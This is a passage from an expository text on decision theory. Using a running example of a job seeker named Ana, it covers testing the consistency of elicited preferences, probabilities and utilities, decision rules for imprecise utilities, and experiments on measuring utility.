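Suppose Ana also considers a post in a third city, with utility $y$, and gives three more answers.

- She prefers the post in the second city to an even chance of the third-city post and a thriving shop, so $x > 0.5y + 0.5$.
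- She prefers the third-city post to a 0.5 chance of a thriving shop, so $y > 0.5$.
- She prefers a 0.7 chance of a thriving shop to the post in the second city, so $x < 0.7$.

Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three are not. The first two imply that $x$ is above 0.75.

A general test detects such conflicts. Imagine a lottery that picks one of Ana's comparisons at random and gives her the gamble she preferred. A second lottery picks a comparison with the same chances but gives her the gamble she rejected. If some choice of chances makes the two lotteries identical, with the same overall chance of every consequence, then no utility function fits her answers, because any that did would give the first lottery a higher expected utility than the second. Otherwise, by a standard theorem on linear inequalities, some utility function fits. For Ana, we can pick the three answers above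 and her preference for a thriving shop over a failed one in the proportions 20, 10, 20 and 1. Both lotteries then give her the second-city post 20 times in 51, the third-city post 10 times, a thriving shop 15 times and a failed shop 6 times.

The test assumes that Ana's answers are strict preferences. If she reports only that one gamble is "at least as good as" another, a utility function that gives every consequence the same number satisfies any list of her answers. When real people's answers conflict, whoever is eliciting them has to treat some as errors.

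### An ordering that looks consistent

The same method works when the utilities are known and the probabilities are not. If Ana would rather win a prize if one event happens than if another does, the states in the first event must have the higher total probability.

In 1949, de Finetti conjectured that any ordering of finitely many events by likelihood fits some probability function if it meets a few simple conditions (Snow, 2005, *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*). The ordering must be complete and transitive. It must place every uncertain event below a certainty and above an impossibility. And if neither of two events overlaps with a third, adding the third to both must not change which of them is more likely. For example, someone who thinks a red ball is more likely than a blue one must also think "red or green" is more likely than "blue or green".

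Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that the conjecture is false. They took five mutually exclusive states, $a$ to $e$, and ordered all 32 events that one can form from them. Their ordering meets the conditions, but it includes these four judgements:

| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| $a$ or $c$ or $d$ | $b$ or $e$ |
| $a$ or $e$ | $c$ or $d$ |
| $b$ or $c$ | $a$ or $d$ |
| $d$ | $a$ or $c$ |

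In each column, $a$, $c$ and $d$ appear twice, and $b$ and $e$ appear once, so the probabilities in the two columns have the same total. But the comparisons require the left column's total to be greater.

Snow suggests treating this as four choices between tickets that pay $1 each if their events occur. Someone with this ordering takes the four tickets on the left and expects them to pay more than the four on the right. But if $a$, $c$ or $d$ is true, two tickets in each column pay, and if $b$ or $e$ is true, one in each column does. Her expectation cannot be right because the columns always pay the same, although she doesn't lose money as she would in a Dutch book. Scott proved in 1964 that an ordering fits some probability function unless it contains a set of judgements that cancel out like this, at least one of them strict.

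Checking only small groups of judgements can miss a contradiction. In *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, Slinko (2007) surveys results on the smallest contradiction in an ordering that meets de Finetti's conditions but fits no probability function. With $n$ states, such an ordering always has a contradiction involving at most $n + 1$ different comparisons. But for every $n$ from 7 to 13, some of these orderings have no contradiction involving fewer than $n$. Someone with ten states in mind could therefore check every group of nine comparisons, find nothing wrong, and still have judgements that no probabilities fit.

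Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also showed that de Finetti's conditions are enough if the agent can compare further, equally likely events, such as the results of coin tosses. Snow doubts that de Finetti would have welcomed coins, since de Finetti wanted probability to rest on a person's own judgements. A bounded agent also has a practical reason to avoid adding coin tosses, because each one multiplies the number of events she has to compare.

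On the other hand, a few well-chosen comparisons can settle many others. Ten states form 1,024 events and over half a million pairs of events. Suppose an agent judges every state possible, and ranks each state except the least likely above all the less likely states put together. Those nine comparisons fix the order of every pair, because the more likely event is always the one containing the most likely state that the two don't share. Christian and Slinko (2005) prove in *Answers to Two Questions of Fishburn on Subset Comparisons* that, with $n$ states, no ordering that fits a probability function can be fixed by fewer than $n - 1$ comparisons.

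Judgements can also cancel out when an agent tries to build her utilities from parts. Suppose Ana wants to rate jobs by adding a number for the salary (1, 2 or 3) to a number for the location (a, b or c). She ranks the nine combinations, from worst to best, as

$$1a,\ 1b,\ 2a,\ 2b,\ 3a,\ 1c,\ 2c,\ 3b,\ 3c.$$

This ranking, which Slinko takes from Peter Fishburn, looks sensible because Ana prefers a higher salary in any location, and prefers c to b and b to a at any salary. But she ranks 2a above 1b, 1c above 3a, and 3b above 2c. The three better jobs have the same salaries and locations as the three worse ones, paired differently, so no numbers for salaries and locations can add up to utilities that match her ranking. This does not make Ana irrational, and each job can still have a utility of its own. But she must ask herself about whole jobs, because how much a better location is worth to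 her depends on the salary.

### From some prices to others

A list that leaves a value open can still set limits on it. De Finetti showed in his "fundamental theorem" that if an agent has coherent probabilities for some events, the probabilities she could coherently give to any further event form an interval, which may be a single point. In *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, Lad, Dickey and Rahman reformulate the theorem as a linear programme and extend it to agents who can give only bounds, or can only judge one quantity greater than another.

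Suppose Ana thinks her new employer will pay her moving costs with probability 0.7 and let her work from home with probability 0.6, but has never considered how likely it is to do both. The probability of both must be between 0.3 and 0.6. It would be 0.3 if the employer were certain to do at least one of them, and 0.6 if it would never let her work from home without paying her moving costs. One more judgement can narrow this range. If she thinks the employer is at least as likely to do neither as to let her work from home without paying her moving costs, the probability of both must be at least 0.45.

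We can also express these limits as prices. Peter Walley's theory of lower previsions starts with the highest prices an agent would pay for certain gambles. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) describes the theory's "natural extension" as the highest price for any other gamble that follows from those prices and coherence. Suppose Ana would pay up to 0.7 for a ticket that pays 1 if she gets her moving costs, and up to 0.6 for one that pays 1 if she can work from home, all in units of utility. The two tickets' combined payoff minus 1 is 1 if she gets both benefits, 0 if she gets only one and −1 if she gets neither. A ticket that pays 1 if she gets both and 0 otherwise never pays less than this, so she should be willing to pay at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3 for it.

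When the agent has set prices $\underline{P}(A_i)$ for tickets $1_{A_i}$ that pay 1 if the event $A_i$ occurs, the natural extension for a gamble $f$, which *Uncertainty measures* (2021) defines, is

$$\underline{E}(f) = \sup\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i \underline{P}(A_i) + c \;:\; f \ge \sum_i \lambda_i 1_{A_i} + c,\ \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how many of ticket $i$ the agent buys, and $c$ is a fixed amount of cash she adds or subtracts. The formula maximizes the value of a bundle of tickets and cash that never pays more than $f$. In Ana's case, the best bundle is one of each ticket with $c = -1$.

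The method works exactly when the stated prices avoid a sure loss. If Ana would pay 0.7 for a ticket on getting her moving costs and 0.4 for a ticket on not getting them, she could spend 1.1 to receive 1, and no probabilities would fit her prices. Setting a price too low is a milder fault. If she would pay only 0.2 for the ticket on both benefits, she would not face a sure loss, but her other prices already imply 0.3, and the natural extension raises the price to that. According to *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008), the corrected price is also the lowest that any coherent way of completing her list would give, so it adds no opinions beyond those her prices already imply.

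Knowing the limits on the probability of every event does not always give the tightest limits on the expected values of other gambles. Suppose Ana will say only that a town's visitor numbers, which may also stay level, are at least as likely to rise as to fall. Then the probability of a fall is at most 1/2, and this is the only informative limit on any event. Now consider a gamble that pays her 1 if numbers rise and costs her 1 if they fall. Her judgement implies that its expected value is at least 0. The limit on the probability of a fall implies only that the expected value is at least −1/2, since that limit allows an even chance of a fall with no chance of a rise. An agent with exact probabilities can state them event by event without losing information, but one with only rough opinions should also say which gambles she would accept.

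### When the agent can compare only simple acts

Linear programming finds everything that follows from an agent's answers, but she may not be able to do the calculation. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, the economist Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey (2023) models someone who understands simple acts well and can judge complicated ones only by comparing them with simple ones.

Suppose a friend offers Ana a café. Trade has four equally likely levels, at which the café would be worth 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 to her. Its expected utility is 0.5, but she can only evaluate acts with at most two different values. An act worth 0 at the lowest level of trade and 0.4 at the other three is not better than the café at any level of trade. It is worth 0.3 overall, and no other two-valued act that stays at or below the café is worth more. An act worth 0.4 at the two lower levels and 1 at the two higher ones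 is never worse than the café, and it is worth 0.7 overall. So she can tell that the café is better than anything worth less than 0.3 and worse than anything worth more than 0.7, but she cannot compare it with her present post, which is worth 0.6.

If she could handle three values, she could treat only the two middle levels alike. Setting both to 0.4 gives a lower bound of 0.45, and setting both to 0.6 gives an upper bound of 0.55. Those bounds would be enough for her to turn down the café without working out that it is worth 0.5.

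Valenzuela-Stookey calls these Simple Bounds preferences. The agent ranks an act $f$ at least as high as $g$ if $f$ is at least as good in every state, or if the best simple act below $f$ is at least as good as the worst simple act above $g$. He assumes that the agent understands every act with two values, and that an act she understands remains understandable if its values are distinguished less finely or the boundary between two of its events moves. From these and some more technical assumptions, he derives a number $N$ such that she understands exactly the acts with at most $N$ different values, ignoring events of probability zero.

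An earlier version of the paper, Valenzuela-Stookey (2020), gives a reason why acts with fewer values might be easier to evaluate. If the agent estimates an act's expected value from a limited sample of past cases, and the act has different values in two events, she has to estimate how often each event occurs. Replacing both values with their true average keeps chance variation between the two events from affecting her estimate, so her error is less spread out.

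The café example shows how this limitation differs from a lack of preferences. Ana knows the probability of every level of trade, and an ideal reasoner could work out the café's value from her answers about simple gambles, but she has difficulty combining them. The model can therefore treat a mixture of two acts as harder to compare than the acts themselves. An agent may easily choose between two bets on which half of a dial a spinner will stop in, but may be unable to choose once we average each bet with a third act whose payoff changes with every position of the spinner. Truman Bewley's model of incomplete preferences rules this out, because an agent in his model prefers one act to another when it has higher expected utility under every probability function in some set, and averaging both acts with the same third act cannot change that.

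Valenzuela-Stookey suggests that an agent who has to choose may be cautious and value each act at its lower bound. With two values, Ana would then value the café at 0.3 and keep her post. He cites experiments in which people undervalue gambles with many possible outcomes. This is evidence that the number of outcomes matters, but it supports the cautious rule more than the incomplete preferences behind it, since people who just dislike complicated gambles would give the same answers.

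### Choosing while utilities are imprecise

Ana still has to decide between keeping her post and moving, and what she should do may depend on why the utility of the new post is a range. De Finetti thought that an interval of probabilities reflects incomplete information about an opinion. He and Savage compared this to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle. We can work out only limits on the triangle's area, but the area still has a definite value. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, holds that a utility can itself be imprecise, so that no single number accurately describes the agent's attitude. Even an ideal agent who lacks experience may be unable to remove the imprecision by reflection. On that view, Ana may need to spend a week in the other city before further questions can help her.

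Several rules tell an agent what to do in the meantime.

| Rule | What it permits | Verdict for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option that no single alternative beats under every admissible utility function | Keep or move |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best under at least one admissible utility function | Keep or move |
| Maximin | The option whose lowest admissible utility is highest | Keep |
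| Minimax regret | The option that could fall least far short of the best one | Move |

Under maximin, she keeps her post, because it is worth 0.6 for certain and the new post might be worth only 0.5. Under minimax regret, she compares how far each option could fall short of the best one available. If the new post is worth 0.8, keeping the old one falls short by 0.2 and opening the shop by 0.25. If the new post is worth 0.5, moving falls short by 0.1. These are the maximum regrets, and moving has the smallest, so she moves.

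One drawback of minimax regret is that adding a new option can change how it ranks the old ones. Suppose Ana could also take a post in a village, which she would enjoy more the less she enjoyed the city, so that the two utilities always add up to 1.3. If the city post is worth 0.5, the village post is worth 0.8, and moving to the city would leave her 0.3 short of the best option. If the city post is worth 0.8, choosing the village would also leave her 0.3 short. Keeping her present post would leave her at most 0.2 short, so minimax regret now favors keeping it, although she has learned nothing new about either original post.

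Minimax regret can also select an option that is certain not to be the best. Suppose that instead of the village post, Ana could split her year between the two cities, which is worth 0.01 less to her than a 2/3 chance of the new post and a 1/3 chance of the old one. Under every admissible utility, one of the two posts is better than splitting the year. But splitting the year has a maximum regret of only about 0.077, less than the 0.1 for moving, so minimax regret selects it. Maximality permits it too, since neither post beats it under every admissible utility. E-admissibility does not, and this seems right if Ana aims to maximise expected utility. Whatever probabilities she gave to the possible values of $x$, each option's expected utility would depend only on the average value of $x$, and at every possible average one of the two posts is better.

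#### Filling the gaps

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, discuss a similar rule that Caspar Hare calls prospectism. It permits an option that has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. They credit Weirich with an extremely similar idea. They defend Competitiveness, which permits an act if, in every state, its consequence is no worse than that of any alternative. A consequence also counts as no worse than another if the agent cannot rank the two. They set aside cases where the choice of act affects how likely the states are.

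The two principles can conflict. Suppose a coin toss decides which post Ana gets, and she can choose between two arrangements.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | New post | Present post |
| Arrangement B | Present post with an extra day's leave | New post with an extra day's leave |

An extra day's leave is worth 0.01 to her in either post, too little to settle which post she prefers. Whichever way the coin lands, she does not consider the outcome of arrangement A worse than that of arrangement B, so Competitiveness permits A. But both arrangements give her an even chance of each post, and B adds a day's leave. B's expected utility is therefore higher by 0.01 under every admissible utility function, so prospectism forbids A.

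Bales and colleagues conclude that we should reject prospectism. Their argument has some force if there is no fact about which post Ana values more, because she could then say that she had ended up with nothing worse, however the coin landed. But if she has an exact utility that her answers have not yet revealed, she already knows that arrangement B has the higher expected utility, so choosing arrangement A would be a mistake.

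A further example shows why a rule must apply to all the choices an agent makes at the same time, taken together. De Finetti and Savage imagined a seller with 100 tickets on an event and 100 against it. In Vicig and Seidenfeld's version, which uses euros, each winning ticket pays 100 euros, and the prices in each group run from 1 to 100 euros. An agent with a probability of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. Another agent, whose probability ranges from 0.53 to 0.73, judges each ticket separately and buys only those that are favourable throughout that range, the 53 cheapest on the event and the 27 cheapest against it. She ends up with 90 euros less than the first agent whether or not the event happens.

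De Finetti and Savage took this as a reason to prefer exact probabilities. Vicig and Seidenfeld object that the second agent's way of choosing is myopic. The 20 tickets she doesn't buy cost 910 euros together and are certain to pay 1,000, so buying them as a bundle is worthwhile under every probability in her range. She misses this because she judges tickets one at a time, and would avoid the loss by applying maximality or E-admissibility to whole collections of tickets. An agent who makes her choices at different times cannot always do this, and if her preferences are incomplete, she may then make a series of trades that leaves her with a loss.

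### Which question to ask next

Ana could avoid choosing between rules by also asking herself whether she would rather have the new post or a 0.6 chance of a thriving shop. If she prefers the post, $x$ is above 0.6 and she should move. If she prefers the gamble, $x$ is below 0.6 and she should stay. If she is indifferent, the two posts are equally good and she can take either.

She would learn more about $x$ from a question that divides the range in half, but it would help her less in deciding whether to move. If she asked about a 0.65 chance and preferred the gamble, $x$ could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.65, and she would not know whether to move. Narrowing the range from a width of 0.3 to less than 0.01 by repeated halving would take five questions, while the question about 0.6 settles the decision in one. The saving grows with the number of consequences, since placing one utility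 within a hundredth of the distance from 0 to 1 takes seven halving questions, and placing ten takes seventy.

Adaptive elicitation means choosing each question based on the answers so far, and stopping when further answers would be worth less than the effort of getting them. One way is to choose the question that leaves the smallest maximum regret after its less helpful answer. Another is to assign probabilities to the agent's possible utilities and choose the question that would improve her decision most on average. The table compares four questions Ana could ask, and its last column treats all values of $x$ between 0.5 and 0.8 as equally likely.

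| Chance of a thriving shop in the question | Maximum regret after the less helpful answer | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.0167 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

Without asking anything, Ana would expect the new post to be worth 0.65 on average and would move. The question about 0.6 has a one in three chance of showing that moving would be a mistake, in which case staying is better by 0.05 on average, so the expected gain from asking is 0.0167. The question about 0.7 is worth nothing by itself. If she prefers the post, she moves as before, and if she prefers the gamble, the new post is worth 0.6 on average, the same as her present one.

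Even the best question may not be worth asking. At the fork in the road that Schwarz describes, calculating took away 0.02. If answering the question about 0.6 took away as much from Ana in time and worry, she would do better just to move. The minimax regret approach uses no probabilities, so she can't use it to work out how likely the question is to change her mind. Ana said that she had no reason to think one value of $x$ more likely than another, but treating them all as equally likely assumes more than that. If she thought lower values more likely, answering the question could be worth the time and worry.

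She may also be unable to answer. Because she is indifferent between her present post and a 0.6 chance of a thriving shop, the question amounts to asking which of the two posts she prefers, and she has no view. Framing it as a gamble may help her find one. If it doesn't, she can ask about a chance further from 0.6, such as 0.55 or 0.65, where one of the two answers would still settle which post she prefers.

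### When more answers lead to the true utility

As Ana answers more questions, her range for $x$ will shrink to a single value only if the chances in those questions get closer and closer to that value from both sides. A thousand questions about chances below 0.5 would leave the upper limit at 0.8. To be sure of finding $x$ whatever its value, she needs questions whose chances come arbitrarily close to every number in the range. However, she needs only finitely many questions to choose between two options, unless the options are exactly equal in value.

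She also has to assume something about her preferences between the gambles she has not compared. Otherwise, she could infer nothing about 0.62 from her answers about 0.61 and 0.63. If she always prefers a higher chance of the thriving shop, and she prefers the post to a 0.63 chance, then she also prefers it to a 0.62 chance. This assumption is enough to find the chance at which she would be indifferent. Expected utility theory lets her use that number to predict her choices between quite different gambles involving the post.

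That last step could fail however many questions she answers. Suppose Ana is cautious and weights the better outcome of a gamble by the square of its probability. Questions about her present post will then lead her ever closer to a utility of 0.6, when the true value is 0.36. More questions of the same kind cannot reveal the mistake, because every answer fits 0.6 perfectly. She could detect it by considering an even chance of her present post and a thriving shop. If her present post had a utility of 0.6, expected utility theory would make this gamble as good as a 0.8 chance of a thriving shop. With her cautious weights, it is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.52, the same as a chance of about 0.72. An even chance of her present post and a failed shop would not reveal the mistake, because both methods make it as good as a 0.3 chance of a thriving shop. Her cautious weights give both gambles a value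 of 0.09, since 0.25 × 0.36 equals 0.3 squared.

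## How reliable the elicited answers are

Comparing Ana's answers to different kinds of question could reveal her caution, but only if people answer carefully enough that a mismatch is unlikely to be a mistake. Since the 1940s, experimenters have tested how reliably people answer such questions.

### Betting against poker dice

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, tried to measure what money was worth to ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The experimenters showed each man a hand of five numbers and named a prize for beating it with a roll of five dice, ranked as in poker. He could bet 5 cents or decline. He knew the odds and played with a dollar he received at the start of the session.

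Mosteller and Nogee gave declining a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. If a man with a chance $p$ of winning is indifferent about betting for a prize $M$, then $p\,u(M) - (1-p) = 0$, so

$$u(M) = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If a man is indifferent to a gamble that gives him a one in three chance of winning a prize, that prize therefore has utility 2 for him. The experimenters kept the odds fixed and varied the prize because they thought most people understood money better than probabilities. The men did not always give the same answer to the same offer, so the experimenters counted a man as indifferent if he accepted it half the time.

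This produced a utility curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to value each extra cent less than the last, while the guardsmen tended to value it more. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices between more complicated bets, and found the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though right in their general direction.

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, pointed out several weaknesses in the experiment. Nearly every choice was between betting and not betting, so a man who enjoyed betting would accept smaller prizes, and his curve would overstate what they were worth to him. The guardsmen may simply have liked the game more. The method also assumed that the men took the stated odds at face value. One could equally assume that each cent was worth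 the same to them and use the same answers to work out how they had distorted the odds. Finally, giving four prizes utilities such as 0, 1, 2 and 3 implies that the steps between them are equal, but the experiment did not test this systematically.

### Six equally spaced sums of money

Davidson and colleagues designed their own experiment around these problems. They hired nineteen male students for stapling and similar work at a dollar an hour, then offered them the chance to gamble with two hours' pay instead. A student who lost it all would have to staple for the rest of the time. (The experimenters had privately promised the university's employment service that nobody would average less than the two dollars.)

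The experimenters needed an event that the students considered exactly as likely to happen as not. A coin didn't work, because most students in the pilot studies preferred either heads or tails. Dice with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three worked for all nineteen students, to within a cent. The experimenters gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of 1, and looked for four more amounts, $c$, $d$, $f$ and $g$. In the table, "or" separates the results of the two syllables.

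| Options the student finds equally good | Utility this gives |
|---|---|
| "Win 6 cents or get $c$" and "lose 4 cents either way" | $u(c) = -3$ |
| "$d$ or $c$" and "win 6 cents or lose 4 cents" | $u(d) = 3$ |
| "$d$ or $f$" and "win 6 cents or get $c$" | $u(f) = -5$ |
| "$g$ or $f$" and "win 6 cents or lose 4 cents" | $u(g) = 5$ |

Other comparisons then test the result. "Win 6 cents or get $f$" should be as good as "lose 4 cents or get $c$", since the utilities in each option add up to −4.

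The theory behind this needs only a finite set of outcomes and one event. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) wanted a theory closer to the conditions in which people actually make decisions. In the version for this experiment, the student must rank the outcomes and must not care which syllable brings which outcome, and the student's indifference between options must be transitive. A further axiom requires the outcomes to be equally spaced in value. Davidson and colleagues regard it as a restriction on which outcomes the experimenter uses, not as a requirement of rationality. The axioms determine the utilities once the zero and unit are chosen.

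Because of this restriction, the experimenter has to search for outcomes with the right spacing. This is feasible with money, which comes in small steps, but Ana could not use the method to value three particular jobs. Davidson and Suppes tried gambles for classical records with seven music students, but Moscati reports that so many of the students' choices were intransitive that even ranking the records was difficult, probably because the students found the records too similar.

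In the money experiment, the students nearly always made the same choice when it was repeated, so the experimenters could not look for an amount at which a student chose each option half the time. Instead, they found the cent at which his choice switched, which gave upper and lower limits on each amount. The limits usually grew wider because each amount depended on earlier ones. For one student, $c$ was a loss of between 6 and 7 cents, but $g$ was a win of between 10 and 23 cents.

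Fifteen of the nineteen students passed the tests. Two of the others disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense and aware that they were choosing erratically. The comparison that determined $c$ was the only one with a sure outcome, so a taste or distaste for gambling could affect it, and the experimenters had to adjust $c$ for about a third of the students. They kept adjusting it until the first check worked, so that check is weak evidence for those students, but the students also had to pass three other checks.

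The experimenters also tested Ramsey's assumption that all gambles on an event reveal the same degree of belief in it. Seven students considered gambles on an event with a chance of 1/4. For five of them, a single degree of belief fitted three different pairs of options, and for four of those five, that degree of belief was below 1/4.

These results come from bets of a few cents, under conditions that removed many sources of error. For instance, students rolled the dice only after making nearly all their choices, because a run of luck had changed people's answers in the pilot studies. Suppes acknowledged in 1961 that such measurements were too fragile to support the larger claims people made for utility theory, and he wanted studies of more important decisions.

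### One indifference, two questions

Ana started with a gamble that gave her an even chance of a thriving shop or a failed one, and looked for a sure outcome that was equally good. She settled on the manager's job. If she later starts with the job and has to say what chance of a thriving shop would make the gamble equally good, she should answer 0.5.

In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) gave people linked questions of this kind. Some people stated the sure amount first, and others stated the probability first. The test does not assume that people treat probabilities correctly. If Ana always gives a 0.5 chance the weight 0.25, both questions still concern the same indifference, so she should still return to 0.5. Distorted probabilities alone therefore cannot explain a consistent difference between the answers.

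Such differences do occur. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe cite several earlier studies, including Hershey and Schoemaker's, in which probability questions made people look strongly averse to risk. Their 1996 experiments let us compare both kinds of question with a third method.

### The trade-off method

In one experiment, people imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which, and having to choose between two operations. With disease 1, the common operation gave them 5 years to live and the new one 2 years. With disease 2, the common operation gave them 6 years and the new one $x_1$ years. They chose the $x_1$ that made the operations equally good. If $p$ is the probability of disease 2, then

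$$p\,[u(x_1) - u(6)] = (1-p)\,[u(5) - u(2)].$$

The experimenters then replaced the 6 years with $x_1$ and asked for an $x_2$ that made the two gambles equally attractive again. The right-hand side is the same, so $u(x_2) - u(x_1)$ must equal $u(x_1) - u(6)$. Two more rounds gave $x_3$ and $x_4$, making four equal steps in utility.

These are the questions that let Ana avoid the effects of her caution. They cancel out distortions of probability here too, because disease 2 always left people with more years, so its weight should stay the same from one question to the next. The subjects did not need to know $p$.

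The average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The gaps grow, so people valued later years less. The same people then named sure lifespans they considered as good as even-chance gambles, and 20 of them also named probabilities. A second experiment used imagined investments. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 for the lowest outcome to 1 for $x_4$. The sure-amount figures are approximate because they are interpolated between group averages.

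| Outcome | Trade-off method | Sure-amount question | Probability question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 years | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 17.0 years | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 23.1 years | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Money, $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Money, $x_2$ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Money, $x_3$ | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Switching from a sure-amount question to a probability question raises the estimated utility of 11.3 years by more than a fifth of the scale. For money, the gaps are smaller, and the difference between the trade-off and sure-amount answers could be due to chance.

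Wakker and Deneffe offer two explanations. The first is that people give extra weight to certainty, so they accept a smaller sure amount and demand a higher probability before they will gamble. Both raise the estimated utilities. The second is that people may pay more attention to whatever they have to adjust, so they give the risk more weight when they are adjusting a probability.

On this reading, people valued extra years and extra money in much the same way, and only departed further from expected utility when their lives were at stake. That may be right, but it assumes that the trade-off answers are the correct ones. The trade-off questions also always came first, because the others used their results, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect of order. The operations and investments were hypothetical. The questions were also hard. The analysis of lifespans left out 13 of the 54 people,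 including five whose answers implied that they preferred less life to more.

The method's main weakness is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so an error carries forward. Suppose someone values every year equally and, starting from 6 years, her correct answers would be 11, 16, 21 and 26. If she answers 13 to the first question but makes no further mistakes, her next answers will be 18, 23 and 28. On a scale from 0 at 6 years to 1 at 28 years, the method gives 13 years a utility of 0.25, but the correct value is 7/22, or about 0.32. Because her first step is 7 years long and the others are 5, she appears to value later years more than earlier ones.

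If she had overstated every step by 2 years, the steps would still be equal, so the mistake would do no harm. Independent errors are worse because they accumulate. McCord and de Neufville, in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), criticize the conventional methods for the same reason, since chained answers can carry a bias forward and even magnify it.

She can detect her mistake by taking two steps at once. She looks for two outcomes under disease 1 whose difference offsets the difference between 6 and 18 years under disease 2. If her steps were equal in value, the same two outcomes would also offset the difference between 13 and 23 years. They don't, because the first difference is 12 years, which is worth more to her than the 10 years in the second.

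### When no utility function fits

A modeller can treat conflicting answers, such as Ana's three about jobs in other cities, as a mixture of real preferences and random error. Suppose the error in Ana's judgement of the difference between two options is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. She will choose the worse option about 2% of the time if the true difference is 0.1, and about 34% if it is 0.02. The modeller looks for the utilities that make her answers most likely.

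Mistakes are therefore most common where they do the least harm. But the questions that would best settle a close decision are also the ones she is most likely to get wrong. If the true difference is 0.02, the majority of five independent answers would still be wrong 23% of the time. Repeated answers may not be independent, since she can remember what she chose before. The Stanford students' answers hardly varied within a session, so the experimenters would have learned little about the answers' accuracy by repeating the questions.

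Another approach is to find the smallest adjustment that makes the answers consistent. Ana's three answers required $x > 0.5y + 0.5$, $y > 0.5$ and $x < 0.7$, where $x$ and $y$ are the utilities of the posts in the second and third cities. Suppose each answer could be wrong by up to $\theta$ of expected utility. The smallest $\theta$ that makes them consistent is 0.02, with $x = 0.72$ and $y = 0.48$, so small slips would explain the contradiction. If $\theta$ had been 0.2, she would have had good reason to start again. The smallest adjustment may not be the true explanation, since she could have made one large mistake and answered the other two questions correctly.

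In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), Echenique, Imai and Saito measure how far people's choices depart from expected utility when they buy payoffs in different states at given prices. They allow relative prices to be distorted by a factor of up to $1 + e$ in each choice, and find the smallest $e$ that makes the choices fit expected utility. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a dollar costs 20% more in the first than in the second. A risk-averse buyer who maximises expected utility would never buy more dollars in the first state than in the second. If someone does, and her other choices need no larger distortion, $e$ is 0.2. This measures how closely she acts like some maximiser of expected utility, but it doesn't limit the error in her estimated utilities, because quite different utility functions may fit her choices about equally well.

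If the errors are systematic, a modeller can try to correct them, for example by lowering Ana's 0.6 to 0.36 if she squares probabilities, but it is hard to know the right correction for a particular person. Wakker and Deneffe report that people on average overweight probabilities below about 1/3 and underweight higher ones, but an individual may differ. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility did well away from certainty but failed near it for about 40% of people. The pattern of failure was strong evidence against the way prospect theory, a leading rival to expected utility, weights probabilities. If they are right, a smooth correction across all probabilities could distort answers that needed no correction, and it would be safer to compare gambles only with other gambles, not with sure outcomes.

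The correction can also change what Ana should do. Wakker and Deneffe accept expected utility as the standard for good decisions and treat departures from it in people's answers as distortions to correct. If Ana agrees that squaring probabilities is a mistake, her present post is worth 0.36 and the shop 0.55, so she should open the shop. If the squaring reflects an attitude to risk that she endorses, the shop is worth only about 0.30 to her, and she should keep her post.

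### Measured or made

Davidson and colleagues treat preferences as dispositions that a person already has, and choices as evidence of them. Wakker and Deneffe designed their method to "construct" a utility, with the client resolving inconsistencies as they come to light. If a different form of question produces a different utility, the person may have had no exact utility beforehand and may have worked one out in order to answer, rather than correcting the measurement of an existing one. This goes further than the constructivism described earlier, in which preferences define utilities, because the preferences themselves may not exist until someone asks.

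Retests seem to favour existing preferences. Davidson and colleagues measured eight students again after a few days or weeks, and seven gave substantially the same results. Three repeated their original choices exactly. In 42 comparisons between sessions, the new limits on an amount overlapped the old ones, and in six they did not. (Moscati, following the 1957 book on the experiment, gives nine stable students out of ten.)

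Two students came back for a third session, and both exactly repeated their second set of choices, which had differed from their first. They may have settled on their preferences during the experiment, or they may just have become better at reporting preferences they already had. The same doubt applies to a 1964 experiment by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, in which two Yale students' choices came closer to expected utility as they grew used to the task. Stable answers show that a person has a utility now, but she may have formed it while answering the questions.

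If Ana already has an exact utility for her post, her answer of 0.6 estimates it with some error, which she can reduce by asking herself the question in several ways and correcting for known biases. If she doesn't, there is no true value for 0.6 to approximate, and the spread between methods shows how much her preferences leave undecided. Averaging the results would hide this. She could still settle on a number by working through the conflicts between her answers, but she should judge it by whether it fits her other choices and whether she still accepts it after reflection.

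Either way, the spread may be too large for her decision. Her 0.6 came from a probability question, the kind that gave the highest utilities in Wakker and Deneffe's experiments. Based on their group averages, an answer of 0.6 corresponds to a trade-off utility of about 0.35 for years of life and 0.54 for money. These figures may not apply to jobs or to Ana, but both are below the 0.55 for her shop, which had seemed the one option she could safely rule out.

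## When a simplified decision gives the same answer as the detailed one

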